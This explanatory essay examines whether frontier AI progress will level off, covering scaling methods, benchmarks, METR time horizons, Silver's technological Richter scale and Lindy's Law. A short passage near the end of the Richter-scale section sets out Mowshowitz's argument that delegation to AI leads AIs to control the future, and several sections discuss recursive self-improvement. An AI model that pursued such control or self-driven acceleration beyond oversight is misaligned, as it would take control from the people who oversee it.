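# Will frontier AI keep improving or level off, and what the answer means for judging AI's limits

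## What it would mean for AI to level off

AI levels off, or reaches a plateau, if the rate at which the best models improve falls to near zero and stays there. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about whether this will happen soon. The answer matters well outside the field because most judgements about what AI will do to a profession or a school depend on a guess about it, often an unstated one. Brian Basgen, who runs infrastructure at Emerson College in Boston, made the guess explicit for universities in *An AI Plateau?* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2025). He suggested that if the language models behind today's chatbots turn out to be a "plateau technology", colleges should treat them as tools for deepening learning.

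The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. A general model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising a contract and attempting a proof. In November 2026 the term covers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which its rival OpenAI launched eight days later, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Models lose this status quickly. GPT-5 had it in August 2025 and was well behind by late 2026, so someone who last tried a chatbot two years ago has not seen the models this dispute is about.

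### Where the gains come from

Frontier models are, at their core, large language models: programs that produce text piece by piece, using patterns they picked up from an enormous body of writing. The oldest way to improve one is a larger training run. The developer has the model predict the next word, over and over, and adjusts it after each error. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Researchers have fitted formulas, which they call scaling laws, for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data or model size grows. Larger runs worked very well for years. Their returns then began to shrink as companies raised the compute a hundredfold and a thousandfold, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who tells the history in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that matches people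 at most intellectual work.)

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that succeeded. This method doesn't need human text to copy, but it is inefficient, because a model may reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether the result was right or wrong, with no information about which pages mattered. Wiblin cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning may be only a millionth as efficient as next-word training for the same amount of compute.

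Developers can also improve answers without changing the model by giving it more computation to work through intermediate steps before it replies. Models built for this are called reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Wiblin attributes more than two-thirds of their improvement to the extra thinking time. Unlike a training run, which a company pays for once, thinking time adds a cost to every question. Companies could afford to go from no thinking time to a minute, but going from one minute to a hundred for ordinary questions would take more chips than the world has.

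It is hard to say exactly how much each method contributed because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out, heavier reinforcement learning and longer thinking arrived within the same few months. Wiblin sees a pattern in which returns on each method fade and companies then find something else to scale up, but nobody knows whether they will manage it again.

### How researchers measure ability

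A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. Because the tasks stay the same, scores are comparable. But once the best models score near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench. Even a more capable model could not score higher on ExploitBench. When scores flatten at the top of a benchmark, the test can no longer measure improvement, so the scores don't show whether AI has levelled off.

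The research institute Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single estimated score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number, and it can only be interpreted by comparing it with other values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Gaps of a few points are meaningful. For example, Epoch AI estimates a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored about three points lower.

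The other common measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. This is not how long an AI can work unsupervised, though many people read it that way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents (models equipped with tools and left to carry out a task) usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

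A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, but it can still consistently fail at some tasks within that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. METR (2026) found that the time horizon grew this way between 2019 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. An S-curve looks the same at first, but its growth slows around a midpoint and the curve flattens at a ceiling. The table compares plain doubling with two S-curves that begin at almost the same pace.

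| Step | Doubling | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 98 |

At step 4 the columns read 16, 16 and 14, which would be hard to tell apart with slightly noisy measurements. By step 10 the largest number is eleven times the smallest. The remark that "every exponential is really an S-curve" therefore gives no clue to where the ceiling is, though it may well be true. METR does not fit S-curves to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

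The shape of a line also depends on the scale. Progress on the ECI looks like a straight line, while METR's time horizon curves upwards. Both can describe the same progress, because each doubling of the horizon corresponds roughly to a fixed number of ECI points, so a straight line on the ECI doesn't mean that progress is slowing. If AI levelled off, the ECI line would go flat and the time horizon would stop doubling.

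### Where the frontier stood in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169.

On 20 November, METR published new time-horizon results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It had added much longer tasks to its task set, which could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. The working-week and doubling figures are second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

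A figure from inside OpenAI looks much more modest. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded in October at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They still failed at more than half, even though the tasks were at most a tenth as long as a working week. The two numbers are compatible because METR's time horizon has mostly been based on self-contained tasks with clear instructions, while OpenAI's figure comes from its researchers' own work. But they give very different impressions of what AI can do, and both are rising.

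### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI is levelling off may mean that progress has stopped or only that it has slowed, and the difference becomes large within a few years. Epoch AI reports that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. If progress stopped now, the best model of November 2027 would still score about 174. At 6 points a year it would score 180, and at 14 it would score 188. Only the first would be a plateau. Even then, a given level of ability would keep getting cheaper. Wiblin recounts that OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass one hard reasoning test in late 2024, and matched that result a year later for $11.

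By November 2026, these two measures showed neither a stop nor a slowdown. Fable 5.2 landed above the ECI trend, though Bogaart and colleagues warn that it is one data point. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and found that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. That has revived talk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which then speed it up further. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones noted in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

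A reader could accept all these numbers and still doubt that AI is becoming more useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and benchmarks favour the same kind of task, so scores could climb without much change in messier work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own offices. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about one release in *AI #197*, where he judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways.

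The last claim is about society. Schools, firms and laws can change slowly even when a model is capable and useful to those who try it. Price alone can hold back adoption if an agent costs as much per hour as the engineer it would replace. This claim is easy to confuse with the others. Basgen's essay opens with the idea that language models are near their limits, but its conclusion that colleges need no wholesale reinvention rests on slow adoption. Adoption could stay slow even if the models improved every month, and it could speed up after they stopped improving.

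The claim that AI cannot design a good test of AI has support today. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). What the claim implies about 2028 depends on what the speaker assumes about progress. If progress has stopped, the limit is lasting, and people who design evaluations can plan their careers around it. If progress has only slowed, the claim means that AI won't design good tests for some years. If higher scores no longer mean more useful models, a model could top a benchmark for designing tests and METR's staff might still find its tests useless. If society is slow to adopt what AI can do, models could become able to design good tests while laboratories still had people write them.

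If none of the four claims holds, the sentence will soon be out of date. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Judging what AI will be able to do by what it can do today assumes that its abilities will stay at their present level. This present-level assumption may be correct, but it is a forecast and needs an argument like any other.

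Most people in the debate hold one of three positions. Those who expect continued improvement think that more compute, new methods and AI's own help with research will keep making AI more capable. Those who expect a levelling off think that current methods will yield less and less improvement before anyone finds a replacement. Others accept that the gains on tests are real but think they overstate what AI can do in practice. The writer Ramez Naam takes this view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

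## The technological Richter scale and what it does with task-by-task progress

ECI points and time horizons measure what models can do, and nobody knows what 14 more ECI points would do to a hospital or a law firm. In his book *On the Edge* (2024), the American statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver graded inventions from 1 to 10 by how much they change society. He called this the technological Richter scale, after Charles Richter's 1935 earthquake scale.

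### Silver's ten levels

The levels and examples in the table are Silver's, as Mowshowitz quotes them in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024).

| Level | What reaches it | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea someone carries out but never spreads | A family's own way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or a prototype |
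| 4 | An invention somebody pays for | A first commercial sale |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | A contender for technology of the year, with some effect outside its field | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade that changes everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
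| 9 | One of the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking the dominant position from humans |

Silver's scale is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale it borrows from, so each level stands for ten times the effect of the one below. As with earthquakes, each level is also about ten times rarer than the one below. His labels reflect this by going from technology of the year to decade to century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey that uses the scale, adds technology of the millennium at 9 and of the epoch at 10. These intervals are only approximate, since the printing press and nuclear weapons, both 9s, arrived about 500 years apart.

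Silver's comparison with earthquakes is slightly off. He describes Richter's scale as a measure of energy but then uses a factor of ten for each step. One step on that scale means ten times the amplitude (how widely a seismograph's needle swings) but about 32 times the energy. With the energy factor, a 10 would have about a thousand times the effect of an 8, rather than a hundred. Nobody can check which factor suits inventions, because no instrument measures their effect and Silver doesn't define a unit for it.

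The placements are therefore judgements, and people disagree about them. Silver put blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6, which would give blockchain about ten times the effect. Mowshowitz thought this made no sense. He cited an estimate by the chatbot Claude that microwaves had already saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, while all cryptocurrencies together had a market value of $2 trillion, which he considered inflated. By those figures the microwave had about twice the effect of blockchain, so he and Silver differ by more than a factor of 20 on a technology that already exists. Mowshowitz then ran a poll comparing blockchain with various 6s. Blockchain lost badly, and he moved it down to a low 6 at best. He also thought credit cards, a low 7 for Silver, could plausibly be an 8.

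If two people who know the scale well can differ by a whole level over blockchain, placements of future AI can't be more precise than that. It's probably not worth arguing over whether AI will be an 8.0 or an 8.5, but the difference between an 8 and a 10 is large enough to be meaningful despite the imprecision.

### A stall in ability could still be "internet big"

In 2024, when the best models were roughly at the level of GPT-4, Mowshowitz used the scale to describe what would happen if AI stopped improving. In the outcome he called "only internet big", AI would advance one more generation, to what he called GPT-5-level, and then get little better. He thought an 8.0 was already certain even without major improvements, because society would spend a long time learning to use what it had. He expected about 8.5 once costs had fallen at least another tenfold, developers had built better software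 around the models, and people had worked them into their lives. That extra half level is a factor of about three. Only 45% of respondents to his Twitter poll agreed that GPT-5-level models would be at least as big as the internet.

On this view, AI would keep rising on Silver's scale even if its abilities levelled off, because its effect would grow as more people used it. The scale reflects both ability and adoption, so someone who places AI at 7 may doubt that the models will get better or that people will use them much.

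Mowshowitz's list of 34 arguments against transformational AI includes doubts about both AI's ability and its effect. One argument, among the few he takes seriously, is that AI is near the top of an S-curve. Another is that intelligence won't matter much because people won't let AI act in the physical world. The list also includes the argument that AI can only do what it can do now, which is almost exactly the present-level assumption.

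A placement on the scale also needs a date. Silver's chart of the levels has a line marking the threshold that AI had already passed. Mowshowitz wanted to move the line up, though he conceded that AI had not yet had as much impact as the technologies at level 7. He was counting future effects that he considered inevitable if civilisation carried on more or less normally. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this ambiguity by asking about AI's impact in 2040.

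The stall Mowshowitz described has not happened, at least if "GPT-5-level" means the level of the model OpenAI later released as GPT-5. On the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-5 by more than GPT-5 led Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in 2024 "GPT-5-level" meant a full generation's improvement, and people can still argue about which model achieved that.

### What one more task adds

Silver grades a technology by its total effect, not by how many tasks it can do. A new ability raises AI's grade only by adding to that total. The arithmetic below is an illustration that doesn't come from Silver or Mowshowitz. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law.

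Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours. If AI does some of the tasks instantly and the person does the rest, the job takes only as long as the person's tasks. Automating a share *p* of those hours therefore makes the job 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, the number of steps is the base-10 logarithm of that speed-up. The last column instead assumes that AI takes a tenth of the time a person would.

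| Share of the job automated | Hours left for the person | Speed-up | Steps | Speed-up if AI takes a tenth of the human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 2 | 9.2 |

Automating the first half of the job might take dozens of impressive new abilities, yet it counts for less than a third of a step on the scale. Going from 90% to 99% automated counts for a full step, though it covers only nine more of the job's 100 hours.

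The difference is larger for single tasks. If the job is split into 100 one-hour tasks, the first one that AI takes over makes the job about 1% faster, which adds 0.004 of a step. The ninety-ninth cuts the remaining work from two hours to one, which doubles the speed and adds 0.3 of a step, about 70 times as much for a task of the same length. If AI takes over the hundredth task as well, no human work remains and only AI's own speed limits the job.

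This means that a new benchmark record is usually weak evidence about AI's level. A task that AI fails at is also weak evidence, as long as people still do many other tasks in the same job. For example, while people still do most of AI research, AI's failure to design useful evaluations for METR hardly affects the overall speed of research. But if AI did everything else, and people still had to design the evaluations, which took one of every hundred hours of the original work, research could go at most 100 times as fast, and this one inability would be the main limit on its speed.

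Even a large speedup in one job may change society very little. If contract reviewers do 1% of a country's work and AI does all of it instantly, the country frees up 1% of its working hours, which is again about 0.004 of a step. To move society up a full step this way, AI would have to take over 90% of all work. But the formula may be too pessimistic, because people can often redesign a job so that it no longer needs the task that AI can't do.

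A technology can have a large effect without saving labour. Silver places nuclear weapons at 9, and they didn't automate anyone's job. A single AI ability could matter enormously if it let someone build a new kind of weapon or cure a major disease. Similarly, Mowshowitz's one worry about AI that stays at level 8 is that it might enable some highly disruptive technology with no defence against it. So learning one more task usually moves AI very little on Silver's scale, but some tasks could move it a lot.

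### From 8 to 10

Mowshowitz claims that any substantial progress beyond GPT-5-level models takes AI at least into the 9s on the scale. Such progress would probably bring superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, or an AGI that could help build it. He rates either as at least a 10, because creating things smarter than people would change more than agriculture or fire did. He can't see what would keep AI at a 9.

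Mowshowitz calls the jump into the 9s "mind-numbingly obvious", but he mostly asserts it. Silver's scale can't justify it either, and its second feature, taken literally, is evidence against it. If each level is ten times rarer than the one below, then out of 111 inventions that reach at least level 8, about 100 are 8s, ten are 9s and one is a 10. Even an invention already sure of an 8 would have less than a 1% chance of being a 10. Anyone who gives AI much better odds needs a reason to think it is unlike other inventions. Mowshowitz's reason is that no earlier invention was smarter than its inventors, so his argument depends entirely on that difference.

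Even people who accept that reason may not expect a 10 to follow soon. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the gap between AGI and superintelligence, meaning an AI that could fit a century of technological progress into one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under two years, 50% that it is under ten and 75% that it is under fifty. Recursive self-improvement would shorten the gap, while it would be longer if each advance requires many people to tinker with current technology before anyone has the next insight, as has been normal so far. AGI and superintelligence don't match levels 9 and 10 exactly, but these estimates suggest that a 10 is about as likely to take more than a decade to follow a 9 as less.

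Steve Newman, in *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, spells out more of the steps. Newman blogs for the Golden Gate Institute for AI and usually argues that people overestimate AI's near-term impact. His "Richter 10.0 AI" needs three things:

- AI that can do nearly anything people can, at least as fast and as well, including work that calls for judgement and taste
- robots that come close to the same standard for physical work
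- advances in materials and manufacturing

A better language model would supply only part of the first. Newman thinks there is a strong case that people will build all this within 50 years, possibly much sooner.

Newman's argument depends on a threshold, the point at which a technology adapts faster than people. When a machine takes over one job, people move to another that the machine can't do. AI may become the first technology to cross the threshold, and it would then learn the new job before people did. In the example of the 100-hour job, AI would take over the last task and whatever tasks people invented next. He compares this to a virus. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies out, but if each infects 1.1, it can sweep through a population. Starting from 1,000 cases, the fiftieth round of infection produces about five new cases at the lower rate and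 about 117,000 at the higher one. A small difference in ability could therefore make a very large difference in effect. Mowshowitz gives no reason of this kind for his jump from 8 to 10.

It is less clear that AI is approaching such a threshold. Newman notes that computers couldn't play a decent game of checkers in 1950, that IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion by 2000, and that AI was beating elite humans at mathematics and coding competitions by 2025. He estimates that annual spending on AI is about 15 times the peak of the Apollo programme. One reader replied that spending measures effort, not results, and that AI hasn't improved by becoming more adaptable. When the reader's father wanted to transcribe handwritten documents, GPT-4o produced gibberish. The reader said that no retraining would have helped, and that his father had to wait for Gemini 3 to do it. This is a good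 objection to the word "adaptable", but if developers keep releasing better models every few months, a worker who has to change jobs may not notice whether a model adapted or a new one replaced it.

Newman accepts that regulation, worries about jobs and bad politics will slow AI down, but only "for a while". To show how AI might get around them, he imagines 10,000 robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and building copies of themselves. If they double every year, there are about 10 million by 2065. If they then double every six months, there are ten trillion by 2075, with as many digital minds working on research. On Ceres, no one would lose a job to the robots, and they wouldn't need permits. But the scenario depends on the robots doing every step themselves. If they had to import even one component from Earth, shipments of that component would limit how fast they could multiply.

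### Giving odds instead of a single level

In an interview about a year after the book, ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, Silver put a 25% chance on AI that "just blows our socks off" on a fairly short timeline, and another 25% on that happening in one to three decades. He gave the remaining 50% to AI that matters more than the internet or the car but doesn't fundamentally reshape human dynamics across many fields. He didn't place these outcomes on the scale, but he rates both the internet and the car as 8s, so even the most modest outcome would be at least a high 8.

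In a January 2025 essay, "It's time to come to grips with AI", Silver had argued that AI would matter far more than a mere "chatbot" even at the 10th percentile of reasonable expectations. Looking back that December, before the models of 2026, Silver (2025), in *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review*, kept that claim but thought the essay had been slightly too confident, because he now expected progress to take a little longer. ChatGPT's terrible poker had made him doubt an extremely fast take-off, though he warned against extrapolating too much from personal experience.

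*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, the experts gave a 32% chance that AI would reach at least level 9 by 2040, while members of the public gave 22%. The experts also gave an average chance of 28% that by 2030 progress would have plateaued close to the level at the time. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question about levels in April and May 2026, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

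| Mean expected level of those who answered both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record) | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These experts treat AI as unlike other inventions. Their odds imply a 16% chance that AI reaches level 10 if it reaches at least level 8, compared with the roughly 1% that the rarity of level 10s would suggest.

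Averaging levels on a logarithmic scale can understate the expected effect. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be an 8 or a 10. If an 8 has an effect of 1, a 10 has an effect of 100, and the average effect is 50.5. That corresponds to a level of 8 + log₁₀(50.5), or about 9.7, rather than the midpoint of 9.

Applying the same calculation to the experts' odds, and counting the remaining 30% of their probability as level 7, gives an expected effect about 14 times that of a level 8 event. That corresponds to level 9.1, compared with their mean level of 8.06. Level 10 has only 11% of the probability but accounts for about 80% of the expected effect. If the experts had given it 1% and moved the other ten percentage points to level 8, the expected effect would have fallen by more than two-thirds, to about level 8.6. Newman notes that the only previous event to rate a 10 is the rise of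 *Homo sapiens*. One precedent seems too little to distinguish a 1% chance from an 11% chance, so these averages are very fragile. They do show why someone who thinks a 10 is unlikely might still spend most of their time worrying about it.

### Disagreements about danger that are really about level

An expected effect of 9.7 measures only how large the effect is, not whether it is good. Silver's chart shows how well or badly things turn out at each level. At level 10, the outcome is equally likely to be very good or very bad, so the two possibilities could cancel out on average.

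Mowshowitz agrees that a 10 has no middle outcome but thinks the odds are worse than even. He argues that people and companies who hand decisions over to AI will outcompete those who don't, until AIs control the future. He is more optimistic than the chart about lower levels. If AI stays in the 8s, he gives the best category of outcome at least a 70% chance. If it had stayed in the 7s, he would have given a substantially good or better outcome at least a 90% chance.

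He also claims that most sensible arguments that AI will turn out fine are really arguments that it won't be a 10. He would like people to say so openly, for example that they expect about an 8 but would be very worried by a 9 or more. Two people might both think that a 10 would go badly half the time, but one gives a 10 a 2% chance and the other gives it 60%. The first then puts the risk of disaster from a 10 at 1% and the second at 30%. They could argue about whether AI is dangerous without noticing that they disagree only about how likely a 10 is.

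The claim is plausible, but Mowshowitz offers no count of arguments to support "most", and some disputes clearly aren't of this kind. For example, he and Silver give different odds for the same level, 10. He also accepts that reasonable people disagree about how hard it is to make AI do what its developers want, and that disagreement would matter even if everyone expected a 10.

People who agree on the level AI will reach can also disagree about when. If one person expects a 10, the top of the scale, in 2030 and another expects it in 2075, only the first would think that a child now starting school will grow up in that world.

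## The case that capabilities will keep improving

People can expect AI to keep improving without welcoming it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, urged AI developers to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He would have little reason to ask for that if he thought progress was about to stop by itself. Others who expect progress to continue usually point to developers replacing one method with another, to how long the trend has lasted, or to the help that AI now gives the people who build it.

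### One method after another

Engineers can improve any one type of aircraft engine only so far, but the airspeed record kept rising for decades because they switched to a better type as each one neared its limits. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), a May 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes three or four generations of engine, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets.

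The table uses made-up numbers to show how this works. Each method follows an S-curve that eventually adds 40 points of ability, and a new method reaches its fastest growth every four years.

| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 39 | 20 | 1 | 60 |
| 8 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 80 |
| 10 | 40 | 39 | 20 | 99 |
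| 12 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 115 |
| 14 | 40 | 40 | 39 | 119 |

Between years 2 and 10 the total rises by about 20 points every two years, which would look like a straight line on a chart. By year 6, method A has almost no gains left, but someone who predicted from this that the total was about to level off would have been wrong. The total does level off later because no method D follows method C, yet there is almost no sign of this in the total beforehand. It gains 19 points between years 8 and 10, then 16, then only 4. A forecaster in year 10 would have had to know that nobody had anything to replace method C in order to predict the plateau.

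AI progress came first from larger training runs and later from reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl already saw the effect of reasoning models in 2025, when they wrote *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* to introduce an update to a safety report backed by 30 countries. That year the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to about 25%. Developers achieved these gains largely without larger training runs. Bengio and his co-authors concluded that more clever techniques probably remained to be found, so AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau.

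They have been right so far. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. But finding one new technique is weak evidence of how many are left to find.

Progress also sped up with reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of ability and checked how well the curves predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

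Part of that acceleration may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. The larger that share, the more total compute a developer needs to scale up reinforcement learning further. A tenfold increase requires only 9% more compute overall if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total, but 5.5 times as much if it starts at half. The horizon was still growing about tenfold a year in November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

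The airspeed record is an awkward example for optimists, because it has not risen since 1976. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody wanted a faster aircraft enough to develop the next engine. Continued progress therefore requires both a new method and somebody to pay for it. AI developers have found both so far, but people who expect a levelling off mainly question whether developers will have enough data, power and money to do it again.

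### Slowdowns that forecasters called too early

Alexander agrees with the slogan that all exponentials eventually become S-curves, but in his essay he objects that people who repeat it tend to assume the bend will come at the moment they happen to be looking.

One of Alexander's examples is solar power. He says the International Energy Agency (which he mistakenly calls the "World Energy Organization") predicted every year in its *World Energy Outlook* that additions of solar power would level out, and every year solar power kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations made a similar mistake about countries with steadily falling birth rates. It kept predicting that the fall would soon slow, but the rates kept falling. South Korea's may have levelled out last year, but Colombia's and Chile's are still going down. His favourite example is an S-curve that a team at the Wharton business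 school fitted to METR's time horizons shortly before a new model scored well above it.

Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong. They are evidence that experts can call a slowdown too early, but not of how often they do. To find that out, someone would have to collect many long-running trends and all the forecasts made about them, then count how many forecasts were right and how many were wrong. Any forecast in 1976 that the airspeed record had stopped rising would count as right.

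### An argument from ignorance

The best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. Forecasters can do this for an epidemic if they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. They know some of what drives AI progress, such as how much data centres cost, but nobody knows why scaling laws work or whether they will keep working. For people who think this leaves AI progress a complete mystery, Alexander proposes a default he calls Lindy's Law, the assumption that a process will continue for about as long as it already has.

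He explains it with geysers. If you read on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, you wouldn't expect it to erupt in the next hour, because you would have to have arrived almost at the end of its cycle. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The same reasoning gives a formula. If you come across a trend at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A seven-year-old trend will last at least *t* more years exactly when that fraction is at most 7/(7 + *t*), which has probability 7/(7 + *t*). Alexander uses seven years because most people date the current era of AI from 2019.

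| Further years | Chance that the trend is still going | Chance that it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 58% | 42% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 41% | 59% |
| 20 | 26% | 74% |
| 63 | 10% | 90% |

The 22% for two years matches Alexander's figure. He also writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average". Seven years is the median, but the mean is infinite because the trend's chance of survival falls so slowly with time.

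These numbers depend heavily on the starting date. If we count from 2012, when neural networks began winning major image-recognition contests, the trend has a 12.5% chance of ending within two years. If we count from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the trend is about two years old and the chance is about 50%. The later date may fit Alexander's rule better, because he says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and reasoning models sped it up. However, the next change of shape could be another acceleration, and the rule doesn't distinguish between that and a plateau.

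The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people ask whether AI is levelling off when a new model disappoints them or when the bills for the next one arrive. The rule also ignores the resources a trend uses up. If AI progress required spending to triple every year, seven more years of it would require more than 2,000 times today's spending. The formula assumes ignorance about the trend, so anyone who knows about this growth in spending should expect the trend to end sooner than the formula suggests.

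Even taken at face value, Lindy's Law does not give a very optimistic forecast. The trend was about six years old when the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a plateau by 2030 a 28% chance. Based on that age alone, Lindy's Law would have given the trend a 45% chance of ending within five years. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a trend can end without a plateau, but the experts were more confident of progress than someone who knew only the trend's age would have been.

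Alexander uses Lindy's Law mainly to shift the burden of proof. If someone says AI will never reach a certain level, he asks for a model of progress that includes numbers for data centres and algorithms and explains where existing models go wrong. If they have no model, he asks why they expect the trend to end sooner than Lindy's Law suggests. This is a fair demand, but it applies equally to anyone who is certain the trend will continue.

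### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Unlike aircraft engines, AI models now help to design their successors. If they do it well enough, they could keep progress going even as each improvement becomes harder to find. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let outsiders examine its internal data. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

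METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents over time, and Anthropic's own surveys and analyses, according to METR's summary, as given by Mowshowitz. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

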